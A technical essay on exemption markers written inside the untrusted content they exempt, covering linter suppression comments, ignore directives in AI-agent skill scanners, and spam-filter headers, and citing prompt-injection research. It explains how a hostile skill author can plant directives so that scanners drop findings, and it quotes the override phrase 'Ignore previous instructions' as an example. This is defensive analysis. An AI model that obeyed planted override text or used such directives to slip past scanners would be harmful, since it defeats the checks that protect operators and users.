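# Exemption markers that live inside the untrusted text they exempt

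## What an exemption marker is and why it matters who can write it

An exemption marker is a piece of text that makes a security filter skip something it would otherwise report. It can be a comment in a program, a header on an email, a tag in a prompt or a field in a file's description. These markers are common and mostly useful, because every filter raises some false alarms that people need to dismiss. They become a weakness when they are inside the content being checked, because whoever writes an attack can then write its exemption too.

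A detector is a program or model that inspects text, code, mail or network requests and reports what looks harmful. Each report is a finding, and a finding about something harmless is a false positive. An exemption is a rule that makes the detector drop, skip or downgrade a finding, and an exemption marker triggers that rule. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the detector and is responsible for its policy. Untrusted text is content from someone the operator has no reason to trust, such as a web page, an incoming email or a downloaded file. A marker is in-band if it is inside the content, where the content's author can write it, and out-of-band if the operator keeps it somewhere the author cannot write.

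### Why detectors need exemptions

ClawHub is a marketplace for skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to learn a task. One of its skills teaches agents to spot prompt injection, which is text placed in a model's input to make the model follow the text's author instead of its user or operator. The skill has to show what an attack looks like, so it quotes the best-known example, "Ignore previous instructions". ClawHub's *Indirect Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) lists three warnings for prompt-injection wording from an automatic scan in May 2026, each in a different file of the skill. The review on the same page explains that the guide uses such phrases as examples. In a companion review, ClawHub concludes that the skill looks safe but still holds it for a human to check because it contains the phrase.

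The mistake is natural because many detectors react more to words than to how the words are used. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several detectors on harmless prompts containing one, two or three typical trigger words. One detector, Granite, flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three, while LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma flagged none. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) notes that the people who built that set of prompts warned that it could understate the problem on realistic text.

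The false alarm rate also depends heavily on the kind of text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured false alarms on harmless tool outputs, the text a program returns when an AI agent calls it. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool outputs in one set of simulated agent tasks. Because a task can involve several outputs and one alarm is enough to stop it, the detector would have halted 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector raised no alarms on the same outputs.

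A false-positive rate of 2% is modest by these standards, but a detector with that rate flags 20 of every 1,000 harmless files. If five malicious files arrive in the same batch and the detector catches them all, 20 of its 25 findings are still false alarms. Someone has to read all 25, and reread the same 20 after the next scan unless the system records that they were harmless. The operator could make the detector less sensitive, but then it would miss more attacks everywhere. An exemption is narrower because it removes one known false alarm and leaves the rule in force.

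### What the marker does to the detector

Let D(x) be true when the detector finds file x harmful, and E(x) true when an exemption applies to x. The filter then follows one rule:

block x if D(x) and not E(x)

Both conditions have to hold. If E looks only at x, the author of x decides the second condition, however good D is.

Suppose a detector catches 95 of 100 malicious files. If all 100 carry a valid exemption marker, the filter blocks none of them. If the operator instead keeps exemptions in a separate list, and none of these files is on it, the filter blocks 95. With a detector that catches 99, the filter would block 99 using the separate list but still none using the marker.

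Not every attacker will use the marker. If d is the share of malicious files the detector catches and m is the share of malicious files that carry the marker, the filter blocks d × (1 − m) of them, assuming that files with the marker are as easy to detect as files without it. With d at 95% and m at 40%, it blocks 57 malicious files in 100. Raising d to 99% would block two or three more, while putting the exemption where file authors can't write it would block 38 more. Operators can't rely on secrecy to keep m low, because honest authors have to know the marker to use it, so its documentation is usually public.

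A separate list can also be wrong, since an operator may exempt a malicious file by mistake. But to cause that mistake, an attacker has to deceive someone, which is harder than typing an exemption marker into the file.

The general fault is old, and MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists it as *Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision* (CWE-807). The entry describes a protection mechanism that depends on an input an untrusted party can change to bypass the protection. MITRE classes the weakness as mostly independent of any particular technology.

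### Three questions to ask of any marker

Who can write an exemption marker depends more on the setting than on the marker. Programmers often silence a code scanner with a suppression comment, a note in the file telling the scanner not to report a finding there. In a company's own code, where only employees can make changes and colleagues review them, the company already trusts whoever writes the comment. But the scanner treats the comment the same way in a package from a stranger, where the stranger wrote it.

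A conventional scanner looks for an exact string, so the operator can find every form of the marker that works and disable it. The operator can't list every form that works when the detector is a language model. A sentence claiming that the text is only a harmless test might sway the model's verdict, even though nobody defined that sentence as a marker. People can also read the marker, which mattered in the ClawHub case because a person still had to look even though the model's verdict was benign.

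An exemption marker can switch off one finding on one line, one rule, a whole file or every check the operator runs, and the more it switches off, the more harm a forged marker can do. The harm also depends on when the marker takes effect. A marker that turns a warning into a note leaves a trace that someone can find later, but if a marker makes the scanner skip the file, D never runs and nobody learns what it would have found.

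These questions concern markers that lower suspicion. A marker can also raise suspicion, as when a researcher labels an archive as containing live malware. An operator can usually trust that label because an attacker gains little by writing it, unless the attacker can add it to other people's content to get that content blocked. The operator can't infer anything from the label's absence.

Steven Bellovin of AT&T Labs Research built a joke on that last point. *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003) is dated 1 April and laid out like an internet standard. It addresses a real problem, which is that firewalls struggle to tell malicious packets of data from merely unusual ones. It proposes using a spare bit in each packet's header, the "evil bit", which attackers must set to 1 and everyone else leaves at 0. Firewalls must drop packets that have the bit set and must not drop any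 others. The scheme is obviously absurd because it needs attackers to cooperate, but the harm comes from the ban on dropping unmarked packets, which turns a mark meant to raise suspicion into an exemption for anyone who leaves it off.

### The telephone network

AT&T faced a version of this problem because for decades its telephone exchanges passed control signals to each other over the same lines that carried customers' voices. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Ritchie and Menard, 1978) describes the system that dominated long-distance lines. A single tone, on or off, gave the state of a line, and pairs chosen from six tones stood for digits and commands. *The great blue box phone frauds* (Flory, 1990) recounts how callers made tones of their own with a device called a blue box. The caller dialled a free or cheap number, and the box played a tone of 2,600 hertz. Equipment at the far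 end of the long-distance line treated this as the end of the call and waited for a new one. The caller's local exchange had received no such signal and kept the connection open. Any customer could therefore write a signal that a distant exchange would act on, and in effect use it to avoid the bill.

The lasting fix was to move control signals onto a separate channel that customers could not reach. The Bell System, AT&T's telephone network, began doing this in May 1976 with a link between Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago, and expected to cover about 80% of the lines between long-distance offices by 1985. It had long known of the idea, but according to Flory, separate signalling was rejected in the 1950s as too costly and too difficult.

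Telephone networks moved to separate signalling mostly for reasons other than security. Ritchie and Menard mention fraud in only half a sentence. They say more about slow connections (10 to 20 seconds on calls over several links), the small number of signals the tones could carry, and the expense of equipping both ends of every voice channel. Separate signalling became attractive when electronic exchanges arrived, because they needed it anyway.

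Security technologist Bruce Schneier's essay *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) extends the comparison to language models. Schneier observes that AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but none of this fixed the general problem, because data and control still shared a channel. Prompt injection has the same cause. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency team, makes the same comparison and adds a story about an actor who slipped a wedding promise into a colleague's copy of the script. The colleague spoke it on set as a line, which raised the question of whether it counted as a vow.

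The telephone company could fix the problem by splitting the channel, but Schneier sees no way yet to do that for a language model, since letting data affect what the system does is much of the point of having one.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes what is likely to come next. An application built on one joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the task needs into that sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database. Attackers can try to slip commands into a database's data too, but a programmer can send the command and the data separately, and the database engine will then never run the data. A language model has no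 equivalent. *ASIDE*, by Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), explains that this is because a model turns each token into a list of numbers that is the same whether the token belongs to an instruction or a document, so the model has to infer the difference from context.

Models often get that inference wrong even without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested 20 models by giving them a passage to edit, followed on the next line by a casual remark from the user. All 20 sometimes worked the remark into the edited passage, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. One model took "I barely slept last night" and wrote the sleepless night into the technical question it was revising. The rate was 19.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for GPT-5.6-sol. Adding a blank line before the remark did not help, but putting explicit markers around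 the passage lowered the rate in 19 of the 20 models, including to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. The experiment tested whether models can tell who wrote what, which an exemption based on authorship requires. It did not test whether they obey hostile instructions.

Zverev and colleagues tried to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. They apply a fixed rotation to the numbers that represent each data token, so the same word is represented differently in a document than in an instruction. Averaged over the models they trained, the success rate of injected instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45% to 36% on a harder one. The method helps, but many injections still succeed on the harder test. It relies on the surrounding software to mark which tokens are data. Because that marking comes from outside the text, a forged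 tag inside a document can't change it.

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue that models of the usual design can never guess perfectly whether text is trusted. Suppose trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and let TV measure how little the model's internal representations of the two overlap, from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (no overlap). The best possible guesser is then wrong in ½ × (1 − TV) of cases, which is one in twenty at a TV of 0.9 and zero only if there is no overlap. Single words clearly overlap, since "you" and "should" appear in both kinds of text. Pant and colleagues assume that the representations in the model's deeper layers also overlap, and they give reasons but no proof. Their result does not cover systems in which a separate program that the model cannot control decides what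 the model may do.

Injected text can do more harm when it reaches an AI agent, which is a language model with tools for tasks such as sending mail, running programs or changing files. The agent takes in web pages, messages and skills that no person has read first, and its output is carried out as actions. The detector that screens this material is often a language model too. In that case, a single reading of the text produces both D and E, and the operator may not know that an exemption exists until someone uses it. According to David C, the possible harm from an injection is then the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

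## Suppression comments in linters and code scanners

A linter is a program that reads source code without running it and reports likely mistakes, such as an unused variable or a badly named function. Code scanners work similarly but focus on security, and some look only for secrets, meaning passwords and access keys left in the code. *Quieting the Static* (2023) notes that most modern tools of this kind let programmers handle false alarms with configuration files or special annotations. The annotations are often suppression comments, which have no effect on the program itself.

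### From comment to missing finding

A typical linter first parses the file into a tree that represents the program's structure. It then builds an index of the lines and rules that each suppression comment covers. Next, it runs its rules on the tree to produce findings. Finally, it drops every finding whose line and rule match an entry in the index, and reports the rest.

Bandit, a security scanner for Python, flags lines that start another program through the operating system's command shell, because this is dangerous if an outsider can influence the command. Bandit's *Configuration* gives an example where the command is fixed and harmless. The programmer adds `# nosec` to the end of the line, and Bandit stops reporting it.

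*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes both warnings and suppressions by file, line and kind. In the simplest case, a suppression hides a warning if all three values match, while a suppression at the top of a file or function covers everything inside it. The three values don't include the comment's author. In the filter rule from the previous section, the linter's rules compute D and the index supplies E. The linter builds that index from the file alone.

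### Four tools and their comments

According to *Configure Rules*, from the documentation for the JavaScript linter ESLint, a disable comment can cover one line, the next line, a block between two comments, or the whole file if it is at the top. The comment switches off the rules it names, or all rules if it names none. ESLint still parses the exempted code, so that code must be valid JavaScript. The documentation advises programmers to use these comments sparingly and to write a reason after two hyphens. The reason is free text that doesn't affect the result, so the comment works even if the reason is false.

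Bandit's `# nosec` comment is meant for lines that someone has reviewed and found acceptable, but Bandit cannot check that the review happened. A bare `# nosec` hides every finding on its line. The documentation warns that this includes any vulnerability added to the line later. To avoid this, the programmer can name the tests to suppress, and Bandit will still report findings from the others.

Semgrep searches code in many languages for patterns that its rules describe. Semgrep's *Ignore files, folders, and code* explains that a `nosemgrep` comment suppresses a match when it is on the match's first line or the line before, and that the comment can name particular rules but doesn't have to. GitLab's *gitleaks on your laptop* says that gitleaks, which looks for secrets, has since version 8.5.0 ignored a dummy secret, such as a fake password in a test, if the programmer puts `gitleaks:allow`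 on the same line.

Naming the rule in a suppression comment keeps the exemption small, but GitLab's *Document nosemgrep comment behavior in SAST* recommends against it for GitLab's own Semgrep-based scanner, because GitLab does not promise to keep rule names stable. Hu and colleagues found 99 comments that had stopped working because the developers of Pylint, a Python linter, had renamed a rule. Naming the rule still seems clearly better for security findings, because a broken comment only brings back a known false alarm, whereas a comment that names no rule keeps hiding any finding on its line.

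### How development teams use them

When the same team writes the code and runs the scanner, putting the exemption in the code makes sense. The comment stays next to the line it applies to when the file changes, and the version history records who added it.

To study what happens under these conditions, Hu and colleagues started with 281 popular open-source Python projects and kept the 46 that showed evidence of using Pylint, which total about 6.7 million lines. In ten of these, they followed individual suppressions through up to 1,000 successive changes per project. They also looked at 46 student projects in Java and JavaScript, mainly to learn why people leave warnings unfixed.

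The 46 Python projects contained 7,357 suppressions, or 1.1 per thousand lines. Fourteen projects had none, while one, salt, had 3,200. Of the suppressions, 35.5% were for warnings about naming and other conventions, and only 0.5%, or 39 comments, were for warnings about security vulnerabilities. The study is therefore weak evidence about how programmers treat security findings, though it is good evidence about their habits in general.

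False positives were the most common reason for suppressing a warning, at 34.4% across all the projects. That figure combines professionals and students, though, and the pattern was different in the Python projects. Of 206 suppressed warnings there, 63 were false positives, while 100 were warnings that developers accepted as correct but chose not to act on, mostly because they preferred their own coding conventions. The reasons come from change histories and from replies by 11 of the 35 developers contacted. So even honest programmers often suppress warnings they accept as correct.

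About half of the suppressions in the ten projects, 952 of 1,873, no longer suppressed anything. Typically someone had fixed the underlying problem and left the comment in place. The share ranged from 3 of 104 in one project to 136 of 138 in another.

A leftover suppression comment can start hiding warnings again. Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which an existing suppression began to hide additional warnings, at least 184 in total. Six of these suppressions had previously been useless. In one test file, a comment near the top originally hid three warnings and later hid 56 more, all about a different part of the code. Comments covering a whole file caused 34 of the 59 cases, although they made up only about one in eighteen suppressions in the projects' latest code. In 36 cases, the suppression began to hide more warnings when someone other than the person who had added it edited the file.

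None of these cases was an attack, but a hostile change would benefit from an old suppression comment in the same way. A reviewer who looks only for new suppression comments would miss such a change because it would not contain one.

### Code from outside the team

An outside contributor usually offers code as a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. If the scanner applies suppression comments in the proposed code, the contributor can silence findings about that code and pass the automatic check. Maintainers who read the change may well notice the comment, but they won't have the finding that would have shown them where to look, and a large change can contain many legitimate suppressions.

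A dependency is a package of other people's code that a program uses. Often nobody on the team reads that code, including its suppression comments. Likewise, an AI agent's operator often doesn't read a skill downloaded from a stranger.

The author and the operator can be different people even when everyone acts in good faith. Red Hat uses several code scanners, including cppcheck, which checks C and C++, on the software in its Linux distributions. In *RFC*, a proposal on the forum of the LLVM compiler project, Red Hat asks to add comments to LLVM's code that silence cppcheck's false positives. This would save Red Hat from sorting through the same false alarms with each release. But anyone who can get a comment into LLVM's code could then remove a finding from Red Hat's scan, so Red Hat would rely on LLVM's reviewers as well as its own. The saved work may justify that reliance when the project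 is well run.

Many scans avoid the problem by not examining dependencies. By default, Semgrep skips the folders where package managers usually put them. Comments in the skipped code can't hide findings, but only because the scan produces none there. Hu and colleagues suggest that scanners should instead report warnings in third-party code under a separate label, since developers often can't fix them but may want to know about them. Such warnings accounted for 6.1% of the suppressions whose reasons they studied.

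### Switching the comments off

The direct remedy is to make the scanner ignore the comments. ESLint's *Command Line Interface Reference* lists the option `--no-inline-config`, which stops comments from changing any rule or setting. Bandit has `--ignore-nosec`. Semgrep applies the comments by default through `--enable-nosem`, and `--disable-nosem` turns this off. Semgrep's paid platform also has a setting that controls inline comments for a whole organisation. All three tools apply suppression comments by default, which suits a team checking its own code but is the wrong default for checking a stranger's.

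Some operators want such a switch even for their own staff. GitLab's issue about `nosemgrep` mentions users who object to the comments because they let people bypass findings through the code rather than through the system where GitLab customers review and dismiss vulnerabilities. The issue itself also recommends dismissing findings in that system.

An operator can also turn off suppression comments in ESLint through the project's configuration file, but if that file is in the same repository as the code, a contributor can propose a change to both at once. Semgrep similarly warns that developers can edit `.semgrepignore`, which lists the files and folders to skip, once it exists. Semgrep's scans for secrets ignore that file. Each tool also has to be configured separately. According to Oxlint's *ignore comments*, this newer JavaScript linter accepts comments written for ESLint to help projects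 switch over, so these comments still work in Oxlint after an operator turns them off in ESLint.

Switching suppression comments off brings back every false alarm they silenced. In the ten projects that Hu and colleagues examined closely, 921 suppressions still worked. Each hid at least one warning and no two hid the same one, so ignoring the comments would bring back at least 921 warnings, nearly all of which a developer had already considered. A team would soon stop reading them. The team loses much less by ignoring comments in an outside package, because they don't record its own decisions. It therefore makes sense to apply suppression comments in the team's own code and ignore them in outside code, even if this means running the scanner twice with different options.

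### Finding comments that do nothing

A useless suppression comment is easy to remove once someone knows about it. ESLint had an option to report such comments in version 5.0.0, as its *Command Line Interface* shows, and a later ESLint proposal was to warn about unused disable comments by default. Pylint can also report useless suppressions, but only on request, according to Hu and colleagues, who write that they know of no other analyser that can. Joelsson (2025), in *RFR*, quotes a proposal to add a similar warning to the Java compiler.

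These reports reduce the number of old exemptions that a later change could exploit. They don't detect a working forged marker, because it hides something and so doesn't count as unused. ESLint Community's *eslint-plugin-eslint-comments* adds rules that check the disable comments themselves against good practice. These rules catch careless comments, but an attacker can write a comment that follows them.

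### Rules that code cannot relax

Ignoring all suppression comments is too broad, since most of them concern matters like line length. The Rust compiler lets the operator decide rule by rule whether code can override a check. Rust's *Lint Levels* describes six levels for each check. Both "deny" and "forbid" make a violation an error, but an annotation in the code can lower the level only if it is "deny". A team can forbid exceptions to the rules against a few dangerous patterns and let programmers make exceptions to the other rules.

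The team can set "forbid" in the source code or with a compiler option. The compiler option is safer when outsiders contribute, because anyone who can edit the source can also delete the "forbid" line.

Even then, the protection usually covers only the team's own code. Another compiler option, `--cap-lints`, sets a maximum level for every check, including those set to "forbid". Cargo, Rust's standard build tool, uses it to silence all these checks in dependencies so that warnings about other people's code don't fill the screen. The exception is the "force-warn" level, which produces a warning whatever the maximum is. Only a compiler option can set this level, not the code being checked. It doesn't stop the build, so someone still has to read the warning.

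Rust also has an "expect" lint level, which helps programmers notice when an exemption is no longer needed. It hides a finding, and the compiler warns if there is no finding to hide.

### Keeping a record of what the comment hid

A linter drops suppressed findings in its last step, when it already has a description of each problem, so it can easily keep that description. Semgrep still creates a finding for code marked with a `nosemgrep` comment and automatically gives it the status "Ignored". The comment's author can remove the finding from the list of open problems but cannot stop Semgrep from recording it.

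The record of a suppression may be lost when results pass to other software. Many scanners write their results in SARIF, a common format that the standards body OASIS published in 2019. tdonaworth (2022) observed in *upload-sarif@v2 Doesn't support suppressions property in Sarif files* that Semgrep marks silenced findings as suppressed in this format, but that GitHub's tool for uploading results did not support the mark. For GitLab, Bhat proposed in *Exclude suppressions reported by semgrep in the artifact* that the report leave out such findings unless the suppression was under review or someone had rejected it. An operator who relies on the record has to check that every program between the scanner and the reader preserves it.

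SecureScan combines findings from scanners such as Semgrep and Bandit, and has three ways to suppress them: a comment in the code, a list of ignored rules in the project's configuration file, and a baseline, which is a snapshot of the findings that already existed when the team adopted the tool. SecureScan's *Suppression* gives their order of precedence as inline, then configuration, then baseline. All three can only silence a finding, so they never conflict, and the order only determines which one is recorded as the cause. More seriously, *Suppression* describes no setting that would protect an important rule from inline comments, and a comment can even use a wildcard to silence every rule on its line.

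SecureScan's `--no-suppress` option shows everything, but it disables the configuration list and the baseline along with the comments. An operator who wants to ignore a contributor's comments therefore has to see all the old findings as well. By default, SecureScan leaves suppressed findings out of the summary it posts on a pull request, and they never cause the automatic check to fail. It can also post a suppression comment beside each finding, which a reviewer can add to the code with one click. This is convenient for false alarms, but it makes dismissing a finding quicker than investigating it.

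Cortex Cloud, a commercial security product, also accepts suppression comments in code. Palo Alto Networks' *Developer Suppressions* (2025) explains that the scanner still creates the finding but marks it "Suppressed". The finding leaves the list of problems to fix but stays visible for audit. A suppression in a pull request doesn't affect the project's regular scans until someone merges the request, so a stranger's comment needs a maintainer's approval before it can affect those scans. Operators can also write policies that depend on whether a finding has been suppressed.

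Both products keep a record, and in both a comment can still take a finding off the list of work to do. But a SecureScan user reviewing a pull request has to ask to see suppressed findings, and a reviewer who suspects nothing has little reason to ask. A third scanner, VaultGuard, offers a simple compromise. According to its *Ignore Rules*, it hides findings suppressed by comments unless the user asks for them, but its summary always includes how many there are. A dozen suppressed findings in a small package from an unknown author are reason enough to look at them.

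## Ignore directives in scanners of agent skills and prompts

Some newer scanners look for prompt injection, exposed passwords and dangerous commands in skills, prompts and the settings that connect an AI agent to its tools. Several have a suppression comment copied from linters, usually called an ignore directive. PromptShield's *Ignore Directives* compares its own version, `promptshield-ignore`, to ESLint's disable comments.

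These scanners need exemptions at least as much as linters do. A benchmark on ramimac.me ran eight skill scanners, using only their fixed rules and no language model analysis, and reviewed the skills they flagged most. None of the 35 skills was malicious. Some appeared on more than one scanner's list, which made 40 cases to judge. The scanner had correctly spotted something risky in 31 of them and was wrong in the other 9.

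But the linter's convention suits skills less well than code. A programming team mostly scans its own work, whereas Aguara, another of these scanners, is meant to catch malicious skills from registries and other untrusted sources. The person who writes the directive is often the person the scanner is supposed to catch. The comment is also riskier in a skill, because a compiler discards comments but a language model reads the skill as text and may read the comments too. Skills are usually written in Markdown, and a hidden comment doesn't appear when a website displays the page, so a person may not see it.

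### Removing findings from the report

Aguara checks skills and MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. It has 193 rules and uses no language model. Version 0.7.0, released on 5 March, added ignore directives (Aguara, 2026).

Like a typical linter, Aguara first indexes the ignore directives, then runs its analysers as usual and removes the findings that match a directive.

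Aguara leaves findings covered by a directive out of all four of its output formats and out of its totals. It also ignores them when it sets the exit code, which other software uses to check whether the scan passed. Suppose an operator wants the scan to fail on any high-severity finding, and a downloaded skill has two of those and three minor ones. If directives cover the two serious findings, the report lists only the minor ones and the scan passes. If they cover all five, the report looks the same as one for a harmless skill. According to the documentation, users should confirm that a directive worked by checking that the list of findings is empty.

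Unlike its ignore directives, Aguara's scan profiles keep findings in the results for audit, even when they soften the verdict on a file, for example from "block" to "flag". Directives could work the same way, so an operator would at least see what a stranger had asked the scanner to overlook.

The directives can't cover a block of lines or a whole category of rules, so an author has to repeat them line by line. Aguara documents a form that names no rule and hides everything on its line, but the search pattern it gives for recognising directives requires at least one rule name. An operator would have to test whether the form without a rule name works.

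Anyone who reads the file will notice repeated directives, but that doesn't stop a stranger from using them. Aguara is free and gives the same result for the same file every time, so authors can see in advance what an operator will see. None of the scan options listed for version 0.15.0 turns the directives off. Operators can still search files from outside sources for the directive's name before scanning, and read any file that contains it.

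### A check that directives can't switch off

One check is unaffected. It looks for a "rug pull", in which someone changes a skill or a tool's description after a user has inspected and accepted it. Aguara computes a hash of each file, which is a short code that in practice changes whenever the content does. It stores the hash in the user's home directory and applies a simple test at the next scan:

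warn if hash(file now) ≠ stored hash

Aguara explains that directives apply to findings on particular lines, while this finding concerns the whole file. That is true, but a developer could easily add a directive for whole files, as ESLint has done. The location of the stored hash is the better protection, because the skill's author can change the file but can't write to the stored hash. Adding a directive to the file changes its hash and triggers the warning.

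However, Aguara runs this check only if the operator turns on monitoring. The first scan has nothing to compare against, so the check can't detect a skill that was malicious when it arrived. It also warns about legitimate updates. Chak's *Skill files are the new supply chain attack surface* describes another gap. A skill can have an agent fetch its instructions from a web address, and whoever controls that address can later change the instructions without changing the file or its hash.

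### Switching directives off

PromptShield's documentation warns that attackers may put ignore directives in user-generated content. A setting turns the directives off, so the scanner reports the threats they would have suppressed. The documentation recommends this setting for automatic checks on code changes, production scanning, server-side validation and systems that take in prompts. It reserves directives for trusted code, test files and documentation examples. A similar split makes sense for linters.

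PromptShield's scanner applies ignore directives by default, so an operator who never reads the warning stays exposed. PromptShield also offers a ready-made check for GitHub projects, which doesn't apply them by default. This seems right, since anyone may be able to propose a change to a public project.

PromptShield also promises not to suppress threats silently, but specifies only that the scanner "may report" that a directive has hidden something. Operators who want to rely on these notices should test whether they always appear.

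### Reasons and reviewers

People who exempt a finding in version 1.2.3 of the scanner Bawbel are asked to write a justified suppression, which names the finding and gives a reason, a reviewer and the date of the review. Someone accepting a real risk can add an expiry date, after which the finding comes back. Chak, who writes for Bawbel, argues that silent suppressions pile up because the reason gets lost, and six months later nobody knows why a rule is off.

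An expiry date is a good guard against forgetfulness because it would make someone look again at leftover suppressions like those Hu and colleagues found. Bawbel can also list the exemptions that expire within 30 days and make an automatic check fail if there are any.

A written justification does not protect against a hostile author, who writes the reason, the reviewer's name and the dates in the same file as the attack. The author can invent a plausible reason, name a real reviewer and leave out the expiry date. Within a team's own project, colleagues can check the name against the version history, but a downloaded skill may come with no history, or with one that the hostile author also controls. The justification could even do harm, since a reader who sees a sensible reason and a familiar name has less cause to look further.

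An attacker may not need to invent a reason or a reviewer. Chak writes that every suppression has needed both since version 1.2.0, but the description of version 1.2.3 still lists plain ignore comments, one kind for a line and another for a whole section. Bawbel shows the line version without a reason.

Bawbel does better at showing what it has suppressed. Its JSON output keeps suppressed findings in a separate list and, since version 1.2.0, accepted findings in another. The `--no-ignore` option overrides all suppressions, as does an environment variable, which the operator sets outside the scanned files. Both are off by default, so operators should turn one on whenever they scan a stranger's skill.

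Agents can write these exemptions too. Bawbel's MCP server lets a user ask an agent to mark a finding as a false positive, and the agent then inserts an ignore comment into the file. An agent that reads untrusted text may follow instructions in it, so a reviewer's name in such a comment is weak evidence that the reviewer saw the finding, unless a person has to approve the change.

### A settings file in the scanned folder

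AgentShield, a scanner for agent skills and MCP servers, records exemptions in a settings file called `.agentshield.toml` instead of in comments. It gives each finding a unique fingerprint. AgentShield's *Suppressions* describes a command that adds the fingerprint to this file, with a required reason and an optional expiry date. Each exemption covers only one finding, and the reason can be any non-empty text.

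Moving the exemption from the skill's text to a settings file helps only if the skill's author can't write that file. AgentShield looks for the file in the folder it is scanning, unless the caller gives it another path. In a team's own project, the file belongs to the team. In a downloaded skill, the whole folder comes from a stranger, who can include a settings file. The exemption is then still in-band, even though the skill's text contains no marker.

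The same settings file can also make AgentShield ignore whole rules, lower their severity or exclude folders from the scan, so the fingerprint's precision doesn't limit the damage. No rule runs on the contents of an excluded folder. The report lists the paths the settings excluded but omits suppressed findings. A separate command lists the suppressions in the settings file and is worth running before trusting a clean result. It is safer for operators to supply their own settings file, because AgentShield then doesn't read the one in the scanned folder.

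Besides its ignore directives, Aguara has the same weakness in its settings file. It reads this file from the folder it scans, and the file can disable rules or make the scanner skip files. Command-line options override the file, so an operator can restore the severity threshold, for example, but none of the options Aguara lists re-enables a disabled rule.

A smaller scanner, sandbox-scan, avoids the problem by keeping its list of exemptions in the user's own settings directory. It doesn't support ignore files inside a project, because malware could add an entry there to suppress its own detection. Each entry switches off one rule for one project, which is less precise than a fingerprint. The design is still safer for outside content, because a stranger can't add an entry just by supplying a file.

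### The four tools compared

The table describes Aguara 0.15.0, Bawbel 1.2.3, AgentShield 0.8.7 and PromptShield's undated documentation. Bawbel released version 1.3.0 on 27 June 2026, according to pepy.tech's *bawbel-scanner*, so its users may want to check that these details still apply.

| Tool | Where the exemption is | Default | Can the operator see what it hid? | Can the operator turn it off? |
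|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguara | Comment in the scanned file, or settings file in the scanned folder | On | No, the finding disappears from the results | No listed option for comments |
| PromptShield | Comment in the scanned file | On in the scanner, off in the GitHub check | Sometimes, since the scanner "may report" it | Yes, with a setting |
| Bawbel | Comment in the scanned file, or a separate ignore file | On | Yes, in separate lists | Yes, with an option or environment variable |
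| AgentShield | Settings file, normally in the scanned folder | On if the file exists | Not in the report, but a command lists the entries | Yes, by supplying another settings file |

For scanning a skill written by a stranger, Bawbel with suppressions overridden and PromptShield with directives off are the safest of these arrangements. Aguara is the least safe, because its directives leave no trace in the report and the operator has no listed way to disable them.

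### Exemptions that need no directive

Even with ignore directives turned off, a file may still be able to exempt some of its own text. To reduce false positives, Bawbel blanks out the contents of code blocks before it scans a file. It also drops a finding if the line before it introduces a bad example, with words such as "Never do this:". Bawbel estimates that the first measure removes about 60% of false positives and the second about 15%.

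These exemptions make sense for a skill like the one on ClawHub that quotes attacks to explain them. But the file's author also writes the code blocks and the introductions, so ordinary formatting becomes an exemption marker, and an agent reads the text inside a code block like any other text. Operators can search for ignore directives, but searching for code blocks isn't useful because legitimate skills are full of them.

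Aguara keeps a finding from a code block but multiplies its confidence score by 0.6, so a score of 0.85 falls to 0.51. It also lowers the severity, so an operator who looks only at serious findings may still miss the finding. Some of its rules drop a match entirely if a certain phrase appears on the same line or in the three lines before it.

### Whether anyone has used a directive in an attack

Malicious skills exist, and the benchmark on ramimac.me included three from one campaign. Five of the eight scanners, including Aguara, detected one of them, a fake command-line tool for a cryptocurrency wallet. The weakness of ignore directives follows from how the tools work, but the documentation of the four scanners reports no malicious skill that used one.

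A lack of complaints from users would be weak reassurance, at least for Aguara, because a directive that works leaves nothing in the report for them to notice. It would be more informative to count the directives in published skills and read the lines they cover. The directives are fixed strings, so they are easy to find, and a companion service to Aguara already scans more than 28,000 skills from six public registries.

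## Headers that let email past a spam filter

An email has a body and headers, which are labelled lines giving details such as the sender, the subject and the route the message took. The sender's software writes the first headers, and each mail server that handles the message can add more. In an expert report for the US Federal Trade Commission, Boneh warns that spammers can easily forge every header except the first "Received" line, which the recipient's own mail server adds. Senders can also make up headers, whose names by convention start with "X-".

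Spam filters, like code scanners, need exemptions because they sometimes block harmless text. One mail server rejected an issue of TidBITS, an email newsletter about Apple computers, because it contained the word "cows". A mark that identified legitimate email would prevent such mistakes, but spammers could copy it. The Irish Times' *US attorney looks for poetic justice in fight against spam* compares the ideal mark to an "open sesame" and asks how to keep spammers from using it too.

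### The Habeas haiku

In August 2002, a Californian company called Habeas launched a mark that it planned to protect in court. The mark was nine header lines, and the first three formed a haiku. Copyright protected the poem, and trademark law protected other parts of the text. Habeas licensed the mark to senders who promised not to send spam. According to TidBITS, individuals paid nothing, most companies paid $200 a year, and firms that specialised in commercial email to subscribers paid by the number of recipients.

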